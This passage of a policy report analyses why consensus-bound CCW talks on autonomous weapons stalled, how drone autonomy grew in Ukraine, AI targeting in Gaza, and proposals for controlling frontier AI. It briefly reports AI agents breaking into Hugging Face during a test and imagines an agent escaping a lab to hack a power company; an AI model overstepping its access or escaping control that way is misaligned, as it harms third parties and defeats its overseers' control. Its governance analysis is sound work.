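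In a CCW meeting, the chair reads out a proposed decision, asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares it adopted. Before delegates reach the subject of the meeting, they have to elect a president, adopt an agenda, confirm the rules of procedure and agree on a programme of work in this way. A state that objects to any of these decisions can hold up everything that follows, and it can demand concessions in return for withdrawing its objection.

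Many multilateral bodies settle procedural disputes by majority vote, but the CCW does not. Consensus there began as a goal and slowly became compulsory, according to an article by Yvette Issar, who works at the Quaker United Nations Office. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) cites her article when describing the disputes that began the week before the Review Conference.

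Russia used these openings repeatedly from 2024 to 2026.

| Meeting | Procedural step | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Annual meeting, November 2024 | Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with limits on observers | Delegates met informally |
| Annual meeting, November 2025 | The parties agreed beforehand to cut three days to one | The meeting lasted 31 minutes |
| Meetings on two existing protocols, 12–13 November 2026 | Russia made its consent to the agenda depend on limits on observers | Both ended without adopting an agenda |
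| Review Conference, 16 November 2026 | Russia blocked the agenda | Delegates met informally, without observers |

The 2024 entry comes from Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024). Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the agenda was blocked on the opening day of the Review Conference.

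The quarrel over observers was mostly about the war in Ukraine rather than autonomous weapons. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years it has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion. Russia called this an abuse of observer status. In November 2026, it demanded that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the whole observer segment stop if any party reported a breach.

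Ireland replied that these terms amounted to "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that they would let one delegation override the conference president. The United States and the United Kingdom also criticized the Russian terms, although both resisted a binding treaty. Russia therefore had much less support for its procedural tactics than for its position on the weapons.

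Russia could also choose not to obstruct. At the preparatory committee in September, it attached similar conditions to the rules of procedure and added that its consent would lapse if observers ignored them. The chair took note, asked whether anyone objected, and moved on within minutes. The rules were the same in November, when a comparable dispute stopped two meetings.

Repeated obstruction also made it hard to find anyone to run the meetings. According to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025), the Ugandan president of the 2025 meeting had accepted the job on the understanding that the meeting would be cut to a day. The Eastern European states gave up their turn to provide a president for the Review Conference, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, could not offer a candidate. The Western group finally nominated Julian Thöni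 of Switzerland in June 2026, leaving him five months to prepare.

A government can also weaken an agreement without objecting to a meeting. On 3 September 2026, the American delegate praised the chair's draft report and called the remaining legal corrections "really a technical exercise". Russia said the draft was a step in the right direction. American and Russian diplomats then spent about 15 hours in a closed session removing provisions, according to a Washington Post report summarized in NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Each government brought a team of about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and the smaller teams struggled to follow the changes.

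According to Human Rights Watch, the final report no longer referred to ethics or to the design and development of weapons, and it covered only humanitarian law instead of all international law. It also dropped the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which delegates had argued over for months. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks, and neither government responded to its questions. Human Rights Watch reports most of the same deletions, which makes the Post's account more credible, though both may have relied on some of the same people.

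Partly because of these tactics, the treaty's supporters lost both of their chances to strengthen the Group's mandate before the Review Conference. In an earlier example, at the November 2018 annual meeting, Russia and a few others blocked a move to higher-level talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*. The campaign press release *Handful of Countries* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) complained that the parties had also left themselves less time for the following year.

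The November 2026 talks failed because Russia and several other governments would not accept what the majority proposed, not because of procedure. Delegates got around the blocked agenda by meeting informally, and they spent most of the week on the mandate itself.

### Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the underlying problem in 1980, in a study of how states managed fisheries in the north-east Atlantic. Under his "law of the least ambitious programme", parties can agree on no more than the least enthusiastic of them will accept if a measure needs the agreement of every important party and they judge it only on its own merits.

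Suppose five states are considering rules of increasing strictness:

- 0: no new text
- 1: voluntary guidelines
- 2: a treaty that restates existing law
- 3: a treaty that adds new limits
- 4: a treaty that also bans weapons that target people

Suppose the options are numbered from least to most strict, and option 1 is voluntary guidelines. Each state has a ceiling, the strictest option it would accept. If five states have ceilings of 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4, consensus produces voluntary guidelines, because two of the states would accept nothing stricter. A simple majority could adopt option 3, which three of the five would accept. More generally, if c₁ to cₙ are the ceilings of n states, consensus cannot produce anything stricter than min(c₁, …, cₙ).

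In the example, the outcome depends on both the rule and the states, so it is misleading to choose one as the explanation. The consensus rule limits the treaty to the lowest ceiling, and the states determine how low that ceiling is. If the two reluctant states raised their ceilings to 3, consensus would produce the same treaty as a majority vote.

Underdal's second condition implies that a reluctant state may accept a rule it dislikes if the parties can link subjects and offer it money, technology or a concession elsewhere in return. The CCW has little to trade because it only makes rules on particular weapons. Nobody in Geneva could offer Russia anything on sanctions or Ukraine in return for a protocol.

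The record fits the law fairly well. According to Løvold, supporters of a treaty dropped the commitment to a binding text to win over both Russia and the United States, and the reported objections to the remaining text came from Russia. If Russia had accepted that text, the conference would probably have adopted a mandate to negotiate, but not a mandate for a treaty. The Russian veto mattered, but it was not the only obstacle to the protocol the majority wanted.

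Delegates also said privately that the Russian head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Claiming to lack instructions is a familiar bargaining move because it lets a diplomat avoid arguing about the merits, but the claim may also have been true. Either way, the other delegations could not get Russia to accept more by talking to its head of delegation.

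The law fits less well in one respect, because the reluctant states accepted more than they had said they wanted. The United States had asked for five years of talks on optional guidelines but accepted a two-year mandate that could still produce a protocol. One diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility", according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. When governments risk public blame for a collapse, they weigh that risk as well as the merits of the text.

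### Other weapons under the same rule

The CCW's history offers a rough test of the two explanations, because the consensus practice has stayed the same while the weapons and the interests have changed. If the rule alone prevented treaties, the parties would not have agreed on any.

| Subject | What the main military powers would have lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | A weapon that few armies had or needed | Protocol IV, 1995 |
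| Explosive remnants of war | No weapons, though they took on duties to clear up | Protocol V, 2003 |
| Anti-vehicle mines | Some mines that armies still valued | No protocol |
| Cluster munitions | Mainly their oldest stocks | Draft protocol failed in 2011 |
| Autonomous weapons | Possibly weapons that they were developing or using | No mandate for a binding treaty by November 2026 |

Campaigners like to cite the blinding laser ban because states prohibited the weapon before armies used it widely. Sweden and the ICRC had pressed for a ban for years, and the United States had resisted. In September 1995, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. The parties adopted the ban, as Protocol IV, the following month.

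The protocol was also narrow enough for reluctant armies to accept. It bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but it allows range-finders, targeting lasers and lasers that disable sensors, even if they sometimes injure someone's eyes. Armies kept almost every laser they had a use for. A ban on only those autonomous weapons with all five of China's features would be similarly narrow, but the treaty's supporters wanted to restrict many more weapons.

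Protocol V requires more work from its parties but less sacrifice, because it does not ban any weapon. They must clear unexploded shells after a war, record where they fired them, and share the information, though often only "where feasible". The United States has joined all five protocols, and in September 2026 its delegate said it had spent more than $385 million on related work the year before.

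The Guardian's claim that the CCW has passed no new weapons law in thirty years leaves out Protocol V, which covers cleaning up after a war. But the parties have not adopted another protocol that prohibits or restricts the use of a weapon since they tightened the landmine protocol in May 1996. This narrower claim is more useful for judging the talks on autonomous weapons because it shows that the parties could no longer agree to limit how wars are fought, even when they could still agree on cleanup.

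Anti-vehicle mines fit the same pattern. The parties discussed a protocol on them in the early 2000s but could not agree. New Zealand told the preparatory committee in 2026 that this was "unfinished business from two decades ago" and acknowledged that states still disagree about the mines' military value.

In the cluster munitions case, by contrast, the states that wanted stricter rules blocked the agreement. By 2011, many of them had already joined the 2008 ban negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel had not joined, and they were prepared to accept a weaker CCW protocol. The draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones under conditions. About fifty states rejected it at the Fourth Review Conference, arguing that it would make weapons they had already banned look legitimate.

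Underdal's law needs a small addition to cover this case. Some states would prefer no agreement to a weak one, so they have a floor (the weakest text they will accept) as well as a ceiling (the strongest). Consensus is possible only if the highest floor is no higher than the lowest ceiling. In 2011, the stricter states' floor was above the military powers' ceiling, so no text could satisfy both.

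The same comparison helps explain why the treaty's supporters gave way in November 2026. In 2011, the stricter states already had a treaty of their own, so they lost little by refusing the draft. Austria and Brazil had no comparable treaty on autonomous weapons to fall back on, and the Group's mandate was about to expire, so they accepted the word "elaborate" to keep the talks going. They could have refused a weak mandate more easily if they had already been negotiating a stand-alone treaty.

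These cases support the view that states' interests determine whether the consensus rule prevents an agreement, since the parties reached agreement where the main military powers had little to lose. But there are only a few cases, and Russia and the Western states were on much better terms in 1995 and 2003 than in 2026. Some of Russia's obstruction, which also stopped routine meetings on landmines and explosive remnants, had more to do with the war in Ukraine than with autonomous weapons. Under a consensus rule, an unrelated dispute can block an agreement that might otherwise have been possible.

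### What a vote would have changed

After the Group's final session in September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW parties. If the CCW decided by simple majority, which is 65 of its 128 parties, those 70 could have adopted a negotiating mandate by themselves.

Treaty conferences often require more than a simple majority. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets a default of two-thirds of the states present and voting for adopting a text. If all 128 parties voted, a treaty would need 86 votes. But some parties usually miss meetings, and abstentions normally do not count as votes. If 70 states voted in favour, opponents would need 36 votes to block the treaty. Only five states voted against the Assembly's 2026 resolution in committee, and Politico's sources named six governments, besides Russia, that resisted binding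 rules at the Review Conference.

By the end of that conference, Reuters was reporting that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Some of this support was probably soft. A government risks little by endorsing a protocol it expects Russia to veto, and it may look at the text more carefully once its vote counts. France, for example, wanted a document with some non-binding parts. Even so, the majority was large enough to survive quite a few defections. If the parties could have decided by vote, they would probably have started negotiations in 2027 at the latest and adopted a protocol within a year or two.

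The protocol might also have been stricter than the Group's elements. Its supporters would not have needed American or Russian approval for each paragraph, so they could have kept the manufacturing ban and the four requirements deleted in September. But they would still have had reason to compromise, because they wanted France, Germany and perhaps China to join.

A vote would not have made the holdouts join. Russia and the United States could have stayed out of any protocol the majority adopted, and they might also have participated less in the CCW if it made decisions by vote. The rule that lets these governments block a treaty is part of the reason they attend. Russia values the convention because, as it told the preparatory committee, the convention balances humanitarian and defence interests through "decisions that will be taken by consensus". The United States praises the CCW for including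 all the key countries.

The treaty's supporters knew this, and it helps explain why they put up with the rule for so long. They could have left the CCW at any time and negotiated a treaty among themselves, without Russia's permission. In an August briefing, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states that still valued international law to go ahead even if others refused to join. By the end of the Review Conference, no group of governments had started such negotiations. Negotiators told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that the weak agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still work. They had chosen to keep the military powers in the talks, which required a text that those powers could accept.

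States can adopt a treaty by vote over the objections of powerful states, but those states may not join. In July 1998, states adopted the International Criminal Court's founding treaty by 120 votes to seven, with the United States, China and Israel among those opposed. The treaty took effect four years later and now has more than 120 members, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have never joined.

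## How far did weapons in Ukraine and Gaza outrun the talks?

While diplomats in Geneva argued over the wording of possible rules, Russia and Ukraine were making ordinary drones partly autonomous. People flew the drones by hand in 2022, but by 2025 both armies were using software that could finish an attack by itself. In most cases a person still chose the target, so a treaty built on the Geneva definition would not cover these weapons. A few drones have apparently chosen their own targets. The definition also leaves out the software at the center of the dispute over Gaza, which recommended targets to officers.

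### The talks and the weapons, year by year

The table lists the main diplomatic steps alongside the weapons that researchers and journalists have documented. Its entries on Russian drones for 2022 to 2024 are based on *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, a chronology from the Ukrainian outlet Frontliner.

| Year | Talks | Fielding |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2019 | Informal meetings, then the Group of Governmental Experts; eleven guiding principles | A few older weapons, such as ship defences and anti-radar drones, can already attack without a further human decision |
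| 2020–2021 | Sixth Review Conference fails to agree on negotiations | UN investigators report a possible autonomous drone attack in Libya |
| 2022 | Group deletes the details from its report | People fly the drones in Ukraine by hand |
| 2023 | Three-year mandate; first General Assembly resolution | Russia claims AI features for its Lancet drone, with little confirmation |
| 2024 | First rolling text | Terminal guidance spreads on Russian drones; Ukraine starts buying AI-enhanced drones |
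| 2025 | 42 states say they are ready to negotiate | Terminal guidance spreads on Ukraine's short-range drones; Russia uses a strike drone with no radio link |
| 2026 | Group adopts weakened elements; Review Conference extends the talks to 2028 | Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet drones in three months; a Russian drone with no operator kills three civilians |

In the Libyan case, the investigators described a Turkish-made drone that could attack without a data link, but they did not make clear whether one had killed anyone that way.

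Russia's Molniya, a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood, shows how much faster the weapons developed than the talks. The first reports of its use date from May 2024, three months before Robert in den Bosch introduced the first rolling text. In September 2025, when 42 states called that text good enough to work from, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the drone's second model. All the mass-produced versions carry basic AI, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

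Volunteers designed the Molniya drone in garages, and the Russian government paid for mass production after the drone had worked in combat. Engineers on both sides also save time by using commercial chips and free image-recognition software. They can change a drone's software without the other side's consent, whereas Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the UN talks, had to find wording that none of the 128 parties would block.

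Expert assessments changed quickly too. In March 2025, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that true autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield". Thirteen months later, CSIS concluded in a study of Russia that Moscow had probably used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The two studies covered different armies, so the change may have been less sudden than it appears. Over the same period, the Group produced three new versions of the rolling text and argued over whether to add the word "identify" to its definition.

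### How terminal guidance works

A small strike drone normally sends video to a pilot, who steers it by radio. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that cut this link within about 200 to 300 metres, just when the pilot needs to aim. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Terminal guidance is software on the drone that takes over the steering for this last stretch.

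The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, demonstrated its version to CSIS. The pilot finds a moving truck in the video and flips a switch. The software draws a red square around the truck and takes control. One algorithm tracks the truck and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps correcting the truck's outline. If a jammer then cuts the pilot's link, the drone still flies to the truck. Russia's Molniya works similarly, but its software follows contrast and movement in the picture without recognising the object.

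In both systems, a person chose the particular truck, and the software steers the drone to it. The software would be selecting the target if a person gave the drone only an area or a type of object and the software picked the truck.

Terminal guidance appears to make drones much more accurate, though the figures are rough. CSIS estimates that it raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, some of which sell this software, so these are informed estimates, not trial results. Kirichenko (2025) gives a smaller increase, from 30–50 per cent to around 80 per cent.

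How much the software helps probably depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that small, cheap drones usually succeed on 10 to 15 per cent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. On these figures, the software would multiply an ordinary pilot's success rate by about six and an expert's by about two. A mission counts as a success if the drone hits any part of a tank or trench, which may not destroy it.

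Even so, better guidance greatly lowers the cost of each hit. Suppose a drone costs $500 and one in eight hits its target, so each hit costs $4,000. If a $100 guidance module raises the rate to three in four, each hit costs $800. CSIS reports a similar saving, with one or two drones needed per target instead of eight or nine.

### How many drones, and at what price?

The largest recent figure is for the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine flies into targets far behind the front. Ukraine has used more than 10,000 of them, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), a September report for the defence publisher Janes. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* gives the price.

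| Side | Item | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Guidance module for a small drone | $50–100 | The Fourth Law, to CSIS |
| Ukraine | AI-enhanced drones ordered in 2024 | 10,000, out of nearly 2 million drones | CSIS |
| Ukraine | Hornets used in about June to August 2026 | More than 10,000 | One unnamed defence source, to Rozouvan |
| Ukraine | Price of a Hornet | $6,000 | Modern Ghana |
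| Russia | Price of a Molniya | $300, or about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link | CSIS |
| Russia | Price of a Lancet | About $50,000 | CSIS |
| Russia | Launches in September 2025 | About 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets | Reports cited by CSIS |

About 0.5 per cent of Ukraine's drones in 2024 were AI-enhanced. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, estimated that the military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million, to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). It is unclear how close Ukraine came to that goal.

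After Ukraine's raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, still judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites that assessment and reports that the software in the raid found and struck targets after the drones lost their signal. A year later, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) described large-scale use of AI on short-range drones from 2025 and on medium-range drones from 2026.

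The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) counts verified strikes by drones of every kind up to mid-June. Units also have a reason to report as many strikes as possible, because each verified strike earns them points they can exchange for equipment. The share of drones with terminal guidance in late 2026 is therefore unknown, but almost certainly far above 0.5 per cent.

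### Drones that choose their own targets

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. It was one of about six drones flying together, none of them transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian experts who examined wreckage from this and similar drones found cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas that would have let an operator steer them. They also found terrain images and code showing which kinds of object the software had learned to attack.

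The experts concluded that someone had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left the software to pick a target there, probably a propane tank. This counts as target selection because no person chose a particular tank.

The evidence is good but incomplete. The experts come from a country at war with Russia, and the wreckage the newspaper's reporters photographed came from two other drones. According to The Insider, Nvidia did confirm from the photographs that the computers were its own. The Insider also reports that the drone never reached the propane tanks because it failed to get around a nearby building. If so, the deaths resulted from bad navigation, and a much simpler drone on a fixed route could also have caused them.

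There is evidence of more than one attack by an earlier Russian drone, the V2U. Ukrainian forces found mobile-network modems in V2Us they intercepted in June and July 2025, but none in those they intercepted in October and November. Without a modem, no operator could choose the target during the flight. CSIS also describes an attack in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route, circled a concentration of vehicles and civilians, and then struck. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the software, but the attack came before V2Us were found without modems, so an operator may have been involved.

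Ukraine may have used such drones even earlier. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports a 2024 trial described by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. Ten small drones flew to the front with instructions to attack anything they found in a given area, and sent back no video. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

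This is the weakest of the three cases. Nobody watched the attack, other weapons could have caused damage at the front, and the main witness sells drones. His company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Small Wars Journal reports that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, and Kokhanovskyy wants to change them. According to Meduza, Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said the country has nevertheless been testing software in Crimea that selects targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from those tests by August 2026.

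The Hornet is harder to classify, and it matters most because Ukraine has used so many. Its software can detect, track and attack targets by itself, and most Hornet strikes used "AI guidance and targeting", according to Rozouvan. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* describes a drone that acquires a target from 300 to 500 metres away and then dives without help. Neither account makes clear whether a person normally approves the target before the dive. If a person does, most of those strikes used only terminal guidance; otherwise, Ukraine has already used thousands of autonomous weapons.

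### "Already here" or only "select instances"?

In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that drones able to strike targets independently had been deployed "in some select instances" but not widely. Campaigners had sounded more certain that summer. The ICRC wrote in June that "autonomous weapons are here" and spreading fast, and in August Stop Killer Robots said armies were now deploying them, for example in Ukraine.

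These statements conflict less than they seem to. The Associated Press attributed its cautious description to activists rather than presenting it as its own finding against the campaign. A weapon can also be in use without being common. The V2U and the Zaporizhzhia drone are reasonable evidence that Russia has used autonomous weapons in combat.

It is harder to show that autonomous weapons are spreading fast. The clearest growth has been in terminal guidance, which people can easily mistake for target selection when headlines call both "AI drones". In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) found that people still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. The Norwegian article adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable for an army.

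"Select instances" therefore describes the confirmed cases better, but the true number is probably higher. The Ukrainian trial took two years to become public. Investigators also need intact wreckage to show that a drone had no radio link, but most strike drones are designed to explode.

### Gaza

The best-known AI systems in the Gaza war suggested targets and did not fly or fire anything themselves. Two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in 2023 and 2024 that the Israeli military was using software called Gospel to recommend buildings as targets and a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that AI helped the military produce 100 targets a day in Gaza, where it had once produced 50 a year.

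Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, said that the Lavender system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. They said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike. At that pace, one officer could have approved all 37,000 in about five working weeks. The six also said that the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10 per cent of the identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, up to 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

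The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a system of this kind existed and that people approved the strikes. They disagree about how much the software decided and how carefully anyone checked. Outsiders cannot settle either question without the military's records.

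Even if the officers' account is accurate, a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover Lavender or Gospel. Both are decision-support tools, which leave the attack to a person, and the Geneva definition sets no minimum time for that person to think. Stop Killer Robots' August briefing makes a similar distinction. It cites reports linking "military AI more broadly" to serious harm to civilians from Israeli use in Gaza and American use in Iran, but names Ukraine as its example of autonomous weapons.

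### What fielding did to the talks

An army that depends on a weapon has more to lose from a rule against it. Fedorov, then Ukraine's first deputy prime minister, said that the country must field AI-powered drones quickly or risk defeat, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. "We need to develop and buy more autonomous drones," he said. The ICRC had this problem in mind when it urged states to act as early as they had on blinding lasers. It is mostly too late to do that for terminal guidance, but perhaps not for autonomous target selection, which no army is yet known to rely on.

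Jamming also changes what negotiators can realistically ask for. The rolling text would have states ensure that people can deactivate an autonomous weapon in time, or that it can disable itself. Removing a drone's radio protects it from jamming but also prevents people from deactivating it remotely. The later V2Us had no modem to receive an order to stop, so they could meet this requirement only by disabling themselves.

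The same development weakens an assumption behind China's narrow 2018 definition, that few armies would want a weapon they could not stop. Russia has since found a practical reason to build one, which makes China's list of features look less hypothetical. The V2U still lacks some of the other features on that list, such as learning to do things people did not expect, so a ban on China's terms would probably not cover it.

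Software updates also complicate any definition. The Fourth Law plans to move from terminal guidance to automatic targeting in stages, on the same kind of cheap hardware. A drone could be outside the treaty when it leaves the factory and fall within it after an update, with no visible change. Defining the weapons by what they can do, as In den Bosch does, helps with this, but an inspector would have to examine the code.

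Fielding weapons also produces evidence of harm. The talks lacked such evidence for most of their history, but by 2026 diplomats could discuss recovered computers and named victims rather than the imagined weapons they had argued about in 2014. This evidence did not strengthen the text. Within two weeks of the New York Times investigation in August 2026, the Group had dropped its requirement that the weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. One ambiguous case was never likely to outweigh the military interests involved, and Russia would hardly have accepted Ukrainian forensic findings as a basis for new rules.

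There is little sign that the use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine changed the main opponents' minds. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed negotiations in 2021, before guidance software had spread, and NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that the same three were resisting binding controls when the Review Conference opened. The United States became more hostile to the General Assembly's resolutions, but its change of government explains that better than the fighting does. India softened its position over the same years.

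Ukraine went from abstaining in the Assembly in 2024 to being open to a protocol in 2026, even though it was using more AI drones than ever. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026). Being open to a protocol carried little risk for Ukraine while Russia could block it. But Ukraine is also a target of such drones, and may want limits on its enemy's weapons as much as freedom to use its own.

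## What is proposed for frontier AI, and how similar is the problem?

By December 2026, about twenty governments had called for international controls on frontier AI, and the United States and China had begun to talk, but no states were negotiating a treaty. The most detailed proposals come from researchers. Their plans would be easier to verify than limits on autonomous weapons, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings. But they would require the leading powers to give up much more than those limits would. Frontier AI also changes quickly, as did drones in Ukraine, which changed faster than diplomats could agree on how to describe them.

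### Appeals at the UN

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement by national leaders and ministers. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by outside experts with enough access to judge the risks.
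- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

The signatories did not ask for a treaty, a pause or a limit on training. This helps explain why Turkey could sign, although it opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

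The original list had 22 names from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and pointed out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed. The United States and China build most of the leading models.

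Britain and France stayed off the list but did not oppose international rules. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said that week he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September to hear from three company heads, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the meeting that states must now regulate AI as they had once regulated the atom.

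Sam Altman of OpenAI warned the council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The third speaker, Clément Delangue, runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer during an OpenAI test.

The American and Chinese replies both objected to outside constraints but otherwise had little in common. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology and warned against an "us-vs.-them clique". He recommended open-source models, which is China's approach.

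The UN also has two bodies for discussing AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with civilian uses, and neither can negotiate rules. According to Aguirre, the panel warned on 21 September that current safeguards were "unravelling". Like the early expert meetings on autonomous weapons, the panel can inform governments but not commit them to anything.

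### Talks between Washington and Beijing

On 22 September, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Two days later, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. (American and Chinese officials had in fact also met to discuss AI risks in May 2024, under the previous administration.)

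At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled another round of the dialogue for November. The White House calls it the "super intelligence" dialogue because Trump prefers that term to "AI" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Both governments said the dialogue was for exchanging views on "risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts valued the new working groups.

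An incident channel could prevent a disaster without limiting anyone's models. For instance, if an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing treated the intrusion as an attack.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the word "negotiate", US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI.

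Bessent describes the agreement in two ways in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), first as human involvement in "any military decisions" and later as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version would not affect most autonomous weapons, since one drone hunting for tanks would not count as a major operation. In his quoted remarks, he does not define human involvement or say how it would be checked. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

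### Two draft agreements

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid anyone to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence, the draft limits training itself.

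The limits are measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. Developers could do training runs of up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would have to hand over their code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Training runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. That ceiling is low even by 2025 standards, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times as many operations.

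Counting operations only works if inspectors know where the chips are, so the draft prohibits keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips using supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, since these would let a developer do more with fewer chips.

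The other proposal is *AI 2040*, usually called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group. *AI 2040* calls itself "a recommendation, not a prediction" and allows much more development than the MIRI draft. According to Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the plan has the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

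| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | Fixed ceiling on training | Shared ceiling on capability that rises in steps, then a five-year pause |
| Chips | All large clusters under monitoring | Nearly all chips in data centres that the other country can audit |
| Research | Bans work that leads towards superintelligence | Makes research transparent to the other side |
| Control | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto | Each country regulates its own companies |
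| If the deal fails | Sanctions, then action to disrupt the project | Each side can destroy the other's newer chips |

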